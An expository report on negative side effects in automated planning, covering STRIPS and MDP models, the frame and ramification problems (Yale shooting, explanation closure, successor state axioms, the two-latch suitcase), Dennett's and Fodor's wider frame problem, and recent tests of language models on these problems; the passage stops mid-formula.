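# Negative side effects in automated planning, from the frame problem to multi-agent systems

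## States, actions and goals, and where unwanted change comes from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a course of action before a machine carries any of it out. The program takes a description of the world, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Those actions usually change other things too. A robot fetching coffee may track mud across the floor and still achieve its goal. Researchers call these extra changes side effects, and call them negative when the people affected do not want them.

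In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, working on logic-based AI, described the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Planning researchers have worked on this and related problems ever since. Much more recently, AI safety researchers began to ask how a machine can do a task without disturbing things the task description doesn't mention. Both groups rely on a few definitions.

### Describing a world in STRIPS

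Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented a planner for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. The name is short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It now refers less to the program than to its way of describing actions, which later planners kept in a simpler form. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), give that simpler form as follows:

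- A fluent is a fact that actions can make true or false, such as "the box is at L1".
- A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment. Any fluent missing from the set counts as false.
- An action consists of three lists: the preconditions that must hold before it, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds.
- A goal is a set of fluents that must all be true at the end.
- A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fluent in the goal.

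One rule computes the result of an action:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

In symbols, δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a) if the state s contains every precondition of the action a. Otherwise the action cannot take place. Deletion comes first, so a fact on both lists ends up true. The TDDD48 online textbook's *formal definition* of planning effects calls this convention add-after-delete semantics.

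A fact on neither an action's add list nor its delete list keeps its old value. This frame assumption saves a great deal of writing, because the alternative is to write frame axioms, separate statements that a given action does not alter a given fact. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) observed in *STRIPS*, an early note on the unfinished program, that an operator typically leaves most facts alone, so they named only the relations it affects and assumed that the rest still held. Classical planning also assumes that nobody else acts and that nothing happens by itself, so the robot's own actions account for every change.

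Planning researchers now usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which extends STRIPS. Its manual, *PDDL*, written for a 1998 planning competition, describes the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain: which facts there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do. This physics covers what happens to a rug, but not whether anyone minds, which has to be specified in the goal.

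### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box from location L1 to location L2 as quickly as possible. A rug lies in the way, and pushing the box over it dirties the rug.

To put this in STRIPS, suppose that the direct route crosses one spot on the rug, R, while a detour over bare floor passes through two spots, F1 and F2. The push action, adapted from the one in Fikes and Nilsson's paper, looks like this:

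```
push(x, y)
  precondition:  robot-at(x), box-at(x), adjacent(x, y)
  delete:        robot-at(x), box-at(x)
  add:           robot-at(y), box-at(y)
```

The initial state is {robot-at(L1), box-at(L1), rug-clean}, plus fixed facts about which spots are adjacent. The goal is {box-at(L2)}. Applying push(L1, R) replaces the two positions, giving {robot-at(R), box-at(R), rug-clean}. Applying push(R, L2) then gives {robot-at(L2), box-at(L2), rug-clean}. That state contains the goal, so the two pushes are a plan. The detour needs three pushes, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will not choose it.

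The last state still contains rug-clean, although the rug in the actual room is dirty. The push action doesn't delete that fluent, so the frame assumption carried it through both steps. Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish an operator, which changes only the program's description of the world, from the routine that makes the robot move. Here the routine dirtied the rug, but the operator left rug-clean in the description.

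### When outcomes are uncertain

A STRIPS action always works, and a state either satisfies the goal or does not. When actions can fail, or when one success is better than another, researchers generally use a Markov decision process (MDP). Like a STRIPS problem, an MDP has states and actions. It adds transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state, and rewards, which are numbers assigned to taking an action in a state. Its solution is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, instead of a plan. A policy still gives an action to take after an earlier one fails, when a fixed sequence of actions may no longer work.

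The value of a policy is its expected total reward. To find it, one adds up the rewards along every course that events could take and averages the totals, giving likelier courses more weight. A discount factor, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the weight on a payoff one period later relative to a payoff now. At γ = 0.95, the figure Saisubramanian and colleagues use in their experiments, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. The value of a state s under a policy π then satisfies

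V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where R is the reward, T is the transition probability and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads.

In the box example, suppose each push takes one unit of time and gives a reward of −1. The direct route is worth −1 − 0.95 = −1.95 and the detour about −2.85, so the best policy crosses the rug. If the push off the rug succeeds four times in five and otherwise leaves the box where it was, the value of being at R becomes V = −1 + 0.95 × 0.2 × V, or about −1.23. The value of the direct route then drops to −2.17, which is still better than the detour's.

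The robot's model in this example has no penalty for pushing the box over the rug, so the rug does not affect these sums. In their own version of the problem, Saisubramanian and colleagues count one unit of time for each action and set the penalty for pushing the box over a sensitive surface at 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. They measure time and harm separately, but if the two were combined in one reward, even the milder penalty would be enough to make the robot go round the rug.

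### Four sources of unwanted change

Klassen and colleagues informally define a side effect as any change to the state that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. By this definition, the robot's own move from L1 to L2 is a side effect, because the goal concerns only the box, though probably nobody would object to it. Objectionable side effects arise in at least four ways, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

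**A step undoes something the plan needs.** Suppose the robot must also finish at its charger, so the goal is {box-at(L2), robot-at(charger)}. A planner that handles the two parts separately might send the robot to the charger first and then back for the box, but leaving the charger deletes robot-at(charger). Raphael (1970) gave an early example in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, in which a robot had to end up at position D with box B2 at position C. The only order that worked was to push the box first and then travel to D. The model and the goal are both complete here, but the planner has to put the steps in the right order or protect a condition until whatever depends on it is finished.

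**An effect follows indirectly from a stated one.** In Raphael's example, box B2 sits on box B1 and moves when B1 moves, although the robot never touches B2. The same would happen to a cup placed on the box in the rug example. The push action mentions only the robot and the box, so under the frame assumption the cup's recorded position stays at L1 even though the cup moves across the room with the box.

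It is better to state once that whatever rests on a thing moves with it, and let the program work out the consequences, than to list the cup among the effects of pushing. Only some boxes carry cups, and the cup might also contain a spoon, as in a similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Fikes and Nilsson did part of this by requiring every derived fact, such as "B1 is next to B2", to be stored with the basic facts behind it, so that it was removed when any of them was. Researchers call the general difficulty of handling indirect effects the ramification problem, and *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes it as the dual of the frame problem. An indirect effect may or may not be harmful, but a planner that fails to derive it cannot take it into account.

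**The model includes the effect, but the goal does not mention it.** Suppose someone corrects the model so that push(L1, R) also deletes rug-clean. The direct plan now ends in {robot-at(L2), box-at(L2)}. This state contains every fluent in the goal, so the two pushes are still the shortest plan. The program computes that the rug will be dirty, but this does not affect the choice of plan, because the program accepts any state that contains the goal fluents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about objectives in general, noting that one that covers a single aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

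Adding rug-clean to the goal solves the problem for this rug, because the direct route no longer achieves the goal while the detour still does. But this works only if someone thinks of the rug. The standard example from Amodei and colleagues is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. They point out that a room may hold too many different kinds of "vase" for a designer to penalise breaking each one. A planner therefore needs a general way to interpret an incomplete goal, such as a prohibition on certain changes or a preference for plans that change little.

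Planning researchers mostly overlooked negative side effects, and Klassen, McIlraith and Muise offer a plausible reason in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. People used to build the model and the goal together by hand, so the goal normally covered whatever the model could express. When the model is learned from data, the person who writes the goal may not even know which fluents it contains.

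**The model omits the effect.** The model may have no fluent for the state of the rug, in which case nobody can write a clean rug into the goal. Or it may have the fluent but the wrong dynamics, like the push action in the first version of the example, which leaves rug-clean true. The second case is more misleading, because someone can add rug-clean to the goal and the planner will still return the direct route, which keeps the rug clean only in the model.

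Klassen, McIlraith and Muise adjust the earlier definition of a side effect to allow for this, counting changes in the real world instead of changes to the state. If "state" means the state in the planner's model, the dirty rug in the first version was not a side effect. Preferring plans that change little would not have helped either, because the model contained no change to the rug for the planner to count. The missing information has to come from outside the model, for instance from a person who objects to the dirt. Alternatively, someone can move the rug so that it doesn't get dirty.

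More careful modelling prevents only some negative side effects. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give three reasons why an agent may not know about these effects in advance. Designers find them hard to foresee, systems end up in settings unlike those they were tested in, and users' preferences are hard to encode.

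These sources overlap somewhat. An indirect effect becomes an omitted one if nobody wrote down the law that produces it, and Saisubramanian and colleagues cite the ramification problem as one reason models are incomplete. For the rug, we can tell whether the goal or the model is at fault by checking the final state that the model computes. If the rug is dirty in that state, the goal needs correcting, and if it is clean, the model needs correcting.

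### Predicting that something stays the same, and keeping it the same

The frame problem is how to represent what an action does without also writing out everything it does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this narrow technical form of the problem "more-or-less solved". A solution helps a planner predict what its actions will change, but avoiding side effects is a matter of choosing actions that leave things as they were. A planner with a flawless solution could correctly predict that pushing the box over the rug will dirty the rug and leave the curtains untouched, and still push it.

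Writers on AI safety have tended to treat avoiding side effects and the frame problem as closely related. Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that avoiding side effects "seems related to the frame problem". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) treats it as a version of the frame problem, because each action has many effects and nobody can penalise all the bad ones explicitly. Both problems involve a list that is too long to write in full, so some default has to replace it. But the frame problem's list, of what an action leaves unchanged, belongs to the model, while the list of bad effects belongs to the objective. Klassen and McIlraith make this distinction in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*. They describe the frame problem as one of encoding the non-effects of actions and avoiding side effects as part of interpreting an objective, although work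 on both has drawn on the idea of minimising change.

Their division is the more useful one because the two defaults fail differently. A program that wrongly treats an action as leaving the rug unchanged ends up with a false description of the room. If it wrongly treats every change as unwanted, its description may still be accurate, but the robot will avoid changes that people would have welcomed. Preserving still depends on predicting, because a planner cannot reliably protect a rug if its model is wrong about what pushing does to it.

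The report next covers the frame and ramification problems, the methods that early planners used to stop steps from undoing each other, constraints on change, and plans that change as little as possible. It then turns to effects missing from the model, the classification of side effects, the trade-off between avoiding side effects and completing the task, changes to the environment, harm that several agents cause together, and a comparison with AI safety research.

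## The frame problem and the facts an action leaves unchanged

To keep a rug clean, a planner must be able to work out which of its actions don't affect the rug. In ordinary logic, this doesn't follow from a description of what each action changes. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered this problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* while trying to prove that one person could telephone another by looking up a number and dialling it. They had specified that the caller had a telephone, that the other person was at home and what each step achieved. The proof failed because nothing in their axioms guaranteed that the caller would still have the telephone after consulting the phone book.

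They repaired the proof by adding to the look-up axiom that the caller's possessions and the other person's location do not change. They called such additions "quite ad hoc" and later in the paper named the difficulty the frame problem.

### Frame axioms and how quickly they multiply

McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, a way of describing change in first-order logic. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so they wrote down particular facts about it. Every fluent therefore takes a situation as an argument. For example, rug-clean(s) means that the rug is clean in situation s.

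*Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) uses the notation that later became usual. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A situation is now a history of actions, so do(vacuum, do(push, S0)) is the situation after pushing and then vacuuming.

Suppose that the robot with the box has just two actions. Push takes the box from L1 over the rug to L2 and dirties the rug, and vacuum cleans the rug. There are three fluents: box-at-L2, rug-clean and door-open. Leaving preconditions aside, three effect axioms cover everything the actions do, in any situation s:

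```
box-at-L2(do(push, s))
¬rug-clean(do(push, s))
rug-clean(do(vacuum, s))
```

Now try to prove that an open door is still open after a push. The proof fails, because all three axioms would also be true in a world where pushing the box slams the door. To rule such worlds out, someone has to add frame axioms:

```
 door-open(s) →  door-open(do(push, s))
¬door-open(s) → ¬door-open(do(push, s))
 door-open(s) →  door-open(do(vacuum, s))
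¬door-open(s) → ¬door-open(do(vacuum, s))
 box-at-L2(s) →  box-at-L2(do(vacuum, s))
¬box-at-L2(s) → ¬box-at-L2(do(vacuum, s))
```

So this example, with three effects, needs six frame axioms. Each pair of an action and a fluent can require two, one to keep a true fluent true and one to keep a false fluent false. A actions and F fluents therefore require at most 2 × A × F frame axioms, which is 12 here. Each of the three effects sets its fluent regardless of its previous value, so each removes the need for two axioms, leaving six. McCarthy and Hayes gave the figure as mn for n actions and m fluents because they counted one condition for each pair.

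An action needs no frame axioms for the fluents it changes, but this saving soon becomes negligible as the domain grows. If a robot has 50 actions and 100 fluents, and each action changes three fluents, there are 150 effect axioms and 9,700 frame axioms. Someone has to think of all of them, and a program has to search through them.

Frame axioms can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an axiom that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, which is false if the object moves into a pot of paint. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel an old conclusion, so adding the paint pot as an exception creates a contradiction unless the original axiom is also rewritten.

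### Assuming that everything else persists

McCarthy and Hayes suggested avoiding frame axioms by attaching fluents to a "frame" and describing an action by the fluents it changes, with all others "presumed unchanged". The STRIPS update rule works much like this, so it doesn't need the six frame axioms above.

This is also fast, because the program updates only the entries that change. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. However, someone has to make the add and delete lists complete. The description of the state must also be complete, because a program that counts missing facts as false can't represent uncertainty about whether the door is open.

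Researchers who wanted to reason with incomplete descriptions looked for a way to state persistence inside the logic, as a default with exceptions. McCarthy's version uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal". Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, write it as follows, where T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s:

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s))

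A fact that is true before an event is still true afterwards, unless something about that event in that situation is abnormal for that fact. This single axiom replaces the frame axioms for facts that stay true, but only if the program can conclude that most things are not abnormal. McCarthy proposed drawing this conclusion by circumscription, which considers only the models in which as few things as possible are abnormal.

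A model is minimal if no other model that agrees with it on everything except AB has a proper subset of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. In the box example, a push would be abnormal for the rug, because an axiom makes it so, and normal for the door, because nothing forces it to be abnormal.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, tested this idea on a very small story. A person is alive in S0. Somebody loads a gun, waits and then shoots the person. They used four axioms:

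1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead and is abnormal for the fact that the person is alive.
4. Facts persist unless they are abnormal, as in the formula above.

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Rival model |
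|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Only abnormality | AB(alive, shoot, S2) | AB(loaded, wait, S1) |

In the rival model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is strange, but circumscription doesn't exclude it. Every model has at least one abnormality, because the shooting is abnormal if the gun is still loaded in S2, and the waiting is abnormal if it isn't. Each of these two models has exactly one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both models are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story.

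The same problem can arise with the rug. Suppose a cover protects it, and the robot removes the cover, waits, and pushes the box across. In one minimal model, the rug gets dirty. In another, the cover is back in place after the wait, though nothing put it there, and the rug stays clean. A planner that reasons this way cannot conclude that its push will dirty the rug.

Hanks and McDermott found the same fault in Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, which both gave the same two outcomes as circumscription. They argued that people build the intended model forwards in time, assuming at each step that nothing unusual happens, while the rival model comes from making the same assumptions backwards from the end. Circumscription compares models by set inclusion, which doesn't take this order into account.

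Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz were already working on repairs. Shoham preferred models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, and Lifschitz extended circumscription so that one could minimise earlier abnormalities first. Both approaches handle simple cases of this kind, but Hanks and McDermott objected that someone had to know the right answer before choosing the rule that produced it, so that "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". They also noted that the preference for late abnormalities isn't always right. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, one may reasonably assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

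### Listing what could have caused a change

Another approach avoids defaults. Instead of writing down what each action leaves alone, one writes down, for each fluent, which actions could have changed it. Andrew Haas proposed this in 1987 for a world with one agent who does one thing at a time. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the method and called its axioms explanation closure axioms. One for the rug would be:

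rug-clean(s) ∧ ¬rug-clean(do(a, s)) → a = push

If the rug was clean before an action and is not clean after it, the action was a push. Any other action therefore leaves a clean rug clean.

Schubert's example is a robot that walks across a room holding an object. If the robot no longer held the object when it arrived, the closure axiom for holding would imply that the walk was an act of putting the object down or dropping it. Walking is neither, so the robot still holds the object. This is an ordinary proof, with no default assumptions that later information could overturn. Apart from the closure axiom, it needs only the premise that different action names stand for different actions.

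Each fluent has at most two closure axioms, however many actions there are. In the small box example, three fluents give six axioms, the same number as before. With 50 actions and 100 fluents, there are 200 axioms instead of 9,700. The axioms stay short if few actions affect any one fluent. Schubert defended that condition with an argument described as intuitive and empirical, not with a proof.

Closure axioms also let a modeller leave an action's effects uncertain. Suppose that dropping an object breaks it if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether a certain object is fragile. Circumscription minimises change, so it implies that the object did not break when dropped and therefore was not fragile. With explanation closure, the modeller can state that only dropping breaks things, which leaves open whether this object broke. This is a considerable advantage for a planner meant to avoid damage,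 because under circumscription it would conclude that nothing broke when it simply lacked the information to tell.

Reiter combined the closure axioms with the effect axioms in 1991. Soutchanski, whose lecture notes include some of Reiter's own slides, gives the construction for any fluent F:

1. Collect every condition under which an action makes F true into one formula, γ⁺.
2. Collect every condition under which an action makes F false into another, γ⁻.
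3. Assume that these lists are complete, so that nothing else ever changes F. Soutchanski calls this the causal completeness assumption.
4. Combine them into a successor state axiom.

Leaving out any further arguments of F, the axiom has this form:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action didn't make it false. For the rug, γ⁺ is a = vacuum and γ⁻ is a = push, so the axiom becomes:

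rug-clean(do(a, s)) ↔ a = vacuum ∨ (rug-clean(s) ∧ a ≠ push)

The door has an even shorter successor state axiom, door-open(do(a, s)) ↔ door-open(s), because neither action affects it. The variable a ranges over all actions, so one formula replaces every frame axiom for its fluent. Reiter's method needs one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, or 150 axioms for the robot with 50 actions and 100 fluents. That figure excludes the axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions. Their number grows with the square of the number of actions, but they are routine and a program can generate them.

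The formula has the same form as the STRIPS update rule, but it also works when the initial situation is only partly known. Even if we don't know whether the door was open at the start, we can prove that pushing the box did not open or close it. Schubert similarly showed that explanation closure can justify the sleeping dog strategy as sound deduction.

### When the list of effects is incomplete

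All of these methods rely on somebody knowing the direct effects of actions. Suppose the modeller forgets that pushing the box dirties the rug. Then γ⁻ is empty, and the successor state axiom for the rug shrinks to:

rug-clean(do(a, s)) ↔ a = vacuum ∨ rug-clean(s)

A program can prove from this that a clean rug stays clean whatever the robot does. The modeller's omission would have been less dangerous with the old frame axioms. If nobody had written an effect axiom or a frame axiom for how pushing affects the rug, the program could not have proved anything about the rug after a push, and a cautious designer could have treated that as a warning. The compact solutions instead give a definite but false prediction. STRIPS gives the same false prediction in the version of the box example where push fails to delete rug-clean.

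A modeller who suspects that pushing the box dirties the rug could instead use explanation closure, naming push as a possible cause without adding an effect axiom. The rug's condition after a push would then be unknown. Reiter's equivalence requires a definite outcome, so a modeller using it would have to add a condition, such as mud on the box, that determines whether a push dirties the rug.

Soutchanski also notes that Reiter's basic method covers only actions that have definite outcomes, take no time and happen one after another. The modeller must also convert indirect effects, such as a cup moving with the box, into direct ones beforehand. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add that the basic situation calculus cannot represent hidden outside events. If a child with muddy shoes walks over the rug while the robot is pushing the box, the successor state axiom gives the wrong answer even though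 it describes the robot's actions perfectly.

Schubert acknowledged that explanations of real-world changes sometimes fail, and that the method suits insulated, predictable settings, such as a room in which one man, one robot and an inactive cat are the only possible agents. Schubert also saw no uniform way to decide which agents in a given domain can affect which fluents.

### Deciding what is relevant

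Philosophers borrowed the term for a wider problem. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces this problem with a story about three robots. One of them, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery. R1 has the bomb's location in memory but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb too.

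The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before taking it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. The bomb explodes again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

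R1 fails because it misses an indirect effect of its action. The other two robots run out of time, and successor state axioms would not prevent this. Such an axiom makes it easy to prove that the walls keep their colour, but R1D1's mistake was to attempt that proof at all. Dennett grants that McCarthy and Hayes used "frame problem" for the narrower problem of representation. He uses it for what Hayes called "the whole pudding", which includes planning quickly with a vast store of knowledge. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines this wider problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" adapt their thought and action to whatever is relevant in a given context.

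Relevance is especially hard to judge for side effects. R2D1 judges it by the project at hand, but a side effect is a change outside the project's goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a robot taking a teacup out of a cupboard updates the locations it needs but ignores a spoon that may be in the cup, because its goal doesn't involve a spoon. This shortcut saves a lot of computation and is harmless if nobody cares about the spoon. But a robot that ignored the rug for the same reason would never find out that it was about to dirty it.

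Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty was more than computing time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents the argument, a robot can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has revised every belief that its action affects. To know when it has finished, it must know which beliefs were relevant. But anything may turn out to be relevant to anything else, just as evidence from any field may bear on a scientific theory. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and concluded that it was a fundamental barrier to explaining belief formation as computation.

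One answer is that people also overlook consequences, so a machine needs only good rules of thumb for when to stop looking for them. Fodor replied that this leaves open how to choose the rules. Fast retrieval does not solve the problem either. A search engine takes only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

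Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so turning off the refrigerator changes a property of every particle in the universe. The logic can handle this easily, since one short formula covers all the fridgeons. But the example shows that "most facts persist" is true only for a sensible choice of fluents, and nobody has a general principle for making that choice. Any method that scores a plan by the number of fluents it changes therefore gives a score that depends on which fluents the modeller included.

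Murray Shanahan, who worked on formal solutions and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, distinguishes the two problems. Logic-based AI has several workable solutions to the representation problem, including extensions for simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and indirect effects, and researchers in the field no longer consider it a serious obstacle. Fodor's objections do not apply to someone who only wants to build useful programs and makes no claim about human minds. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) is more dismissive and describes the philosophical objections as "merely superficially related" to the original difficulty.

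Shanahan's division seems right for planning. A planner with a fixed list of fluents never has to answer Fodor's question, because its designer already answered it by choosing the list. For the same reason, the planner can't take into account anything the designer failed to consider.

### Tests on language models

Large language models have no list of fluents and no successor state axioms, so researchers have begun to study how they handle both problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests the wider one. The prompt gives the model the role of a city guide and lists ten circumstances, including an old café, a building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. The model must identify which of them affect the route to the library. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the user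 also wants to take a train to a museum, and requests a better route.

Oka ran the prompt five times on each of 13 model versions, with no worked examples. ChatGPT-4o scored the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, including how well they selected relevant information and responded to new information. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0.

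The open models in the test were all small, with fewer than four billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3 mini averaged 28.0 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct 27.8, while the other seven versions scored 19 or less. Instruction training made a large difference at three billion parameters, where the Llama model without it averaged only 5.4.

Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities that the frame problem calls for, but the test supports a weaker conclusion. The prompt lists all ten circumstances, so the model only has to sort them, whereas Dennett's robots had to find what mattered among everything they knew. One of the tested models also did the marking. Oka hid the models' names from it, but no human checked whether its marks were sensible. Oka ran no significance tests because five runs per model were too few.

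*ProRAC* (2025) comes closer to the original problem. It presents a method in which a language model works out the effects of actions. The method gave consistently strong results with DeepSeek-V3 across three benchmarks. The paper relates the types of remaining errors to the frame problem, overlooked indirect effects, and the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything an action requires to succeed. Some models also failed to apply preconditions and effects stated in the domain description.

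The models named in these two papers were all released in 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Oka's test on models released in 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems.

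## The ramification problem and indirect effects

To write a successor state axiom, a modeller has to know every action that can change a fluent. This is hard when effects set off further effects. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, imagines someone flipping a light switch. The bulb goes out, somebody in the dark room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. The only direct effect of the action is the switch's new position. The other effects are indirect and follow from that change, the state of the room and general laws about how the things in it depend on each other. To solve the ramification problem, a program has to derive the indirect effects from such laws, so that nobody needs to list them under every action.

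Thielscher suggests, as an informal rule, that an action's indirect effects include whatever happens until someone can act again. If a person could catch the chair before it damages the television, the damage belongs to a later step.

### Why listing the effects fails

*Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) gives an example from programming. In a large C program, many pointers may refer to the same place in memory, so changing the value of one changes the values of the others. To list the effects of a single change, a programmer would have to know where every pointer currently points. But one short rule, that pointers to the same location have the same value, accounts for all of these effects.

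Thielscher shows how quickly such a list can grow. Suppose one switch serves n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, and a bulb lights when both of its switches are closed. If every action description has fixed effects, as in basic STRIPS, the shared switch needs a separate description for each combination of switch positions. That makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Thielscher's own method needs four causal statements per circuit, or 40. If the modeller adds a law later, they may also have to rewrite all the old descriptions, whereas the causal statements stay the same.

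### The suitcase with two latches

The best-known test case comes from Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*. A suitcase has two latches and is open whenever both are up:

up1 ∧ up2 → open

At the start, latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Someone then raises latch 1. If nothing else changed, both latches would be up and the suitcase would still be closed, which breaks the law that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up. So something else has to change, and anyone who has used a suitcase knows that it will open.

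One natural way for a program to reach this answer is to look for the smallest change that satisfies the law. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith's possible worlds approach, from 1988, adds the new fact to the description of the world and keeps as many old facts as possible. Here it could keep up2 or ¬open, but the law rules out keeping both. If it keeps up2, the suitcase must be open, and if it keeps ¬open, latch 2 must be down. Neither choice keeps everything that the other does, so the approach allows both outcomes.

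Marianne Winslett's possible models approach, from the same year, compares complete states. A state is a possible result if it contains the direct effects, obeys the laws and is minimal, meaning that no other such state changes only some of the same fluents. Four states have latch 1 up:

| Latch 2 | Suitcase | What changed | Possible result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | closed | latch 1 | no, breaks the law |
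| up | open | latch 1, suitcase | yes |
| down | closed | latch 1, latch 2 | yes |
| down | open | latch 1, latch 2, suitcase | no, not minimal |

So Winslett's approach also allows latch 2 to drop by itself while the suitcase stays closed. A planner using either approach could never guarantee that raising the latch would open the suitcase.

The planner would have similar trouble with a cup standing on the box that the robot pushes. One law of the domain is that anything resting on the box is where the box is. After a push, the smallest changes that satisfy this law include the cup moving with the box and the cup coming off and staying behind. The planner would therefore have to allow for the cup coming off whenever the robot pushes the box.

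The suitcase law is logically equivalent to up1 ∧ ¬open → ¬up2. If we see latch 1 up and the suitcase closed, we can correctly conclude that latch 2 is down, but the formula doesn't describe a way of lowering latch 2. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, argues that such laws only rule out certain states and carry no information about causes. If a light is on in every state in which a switch is closed, the switch may control the light, or the two may have a common cause.

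Vladimir Lifschitz proposed in 1990 to divide fluents into two classes and have a program change those in the second class when it has a choice. If the latches are in the first class and the suitcase is in the second, the suitcase opens as it should.

Thielscher found a circuit in which one switch belongs in both classes. Switch 1 connects the battery to a lamp when it is up and to a relay when it is down. The lamp also needs switch 2 closed, and the relay needs switch 3 closed. An active relay pulls switch 2 open. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed and switch 3 is open.

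Closing switch 3 should activate the relay and open switch 2. But if all switches are in the class that tends not to change, the program also accepts a result in which switch 1 moves up and the lamp comes on. In both results, one switch moves besides switch 3. Switch 2 should stay as it is when the lamp can change instead, but it should open when the relay is activated, so neither class suits it. A third class would fix this example, but the modeller would have to work out the circuit's indirect effects, which the program was supposed to do, before assigning the classes.

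### Laws with a direction

In the 1990s several researchers put the missing information into the laws themselves. Lin did it with a new predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes the fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase law becomes:

up1(s) ∧ up2(s) → Caused(open, true, s)

A fluent takes the value that something causes it to have, and otherwise keeps its old value. The program assumes as few causes as the axioms allow. Raising latch 1 causes up1 to be true. No axiom provides a cause for latch 2 to drop, so it must stay up. Both latches are now up, which by the law causes the suitcase to be open.

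Lin's predicate does not specify what the cause is. McCain argues that this is enough for prediction and planning, but not for explanation. Suppose one switch controls lamps A and B. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, so a program can safely predict B from A. But it would be wrong to explain that B is on "because A is on".

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, use one-way rules instead. The rule up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open lets a program derive open from the two latches, but not ¬up2 from up1 and ¬open. Let S be the old state, E the direct effects and S′ a candidate for the new state. The candidate is a possible result if

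S′ = Cn((S ∩ S′) ∪ E)

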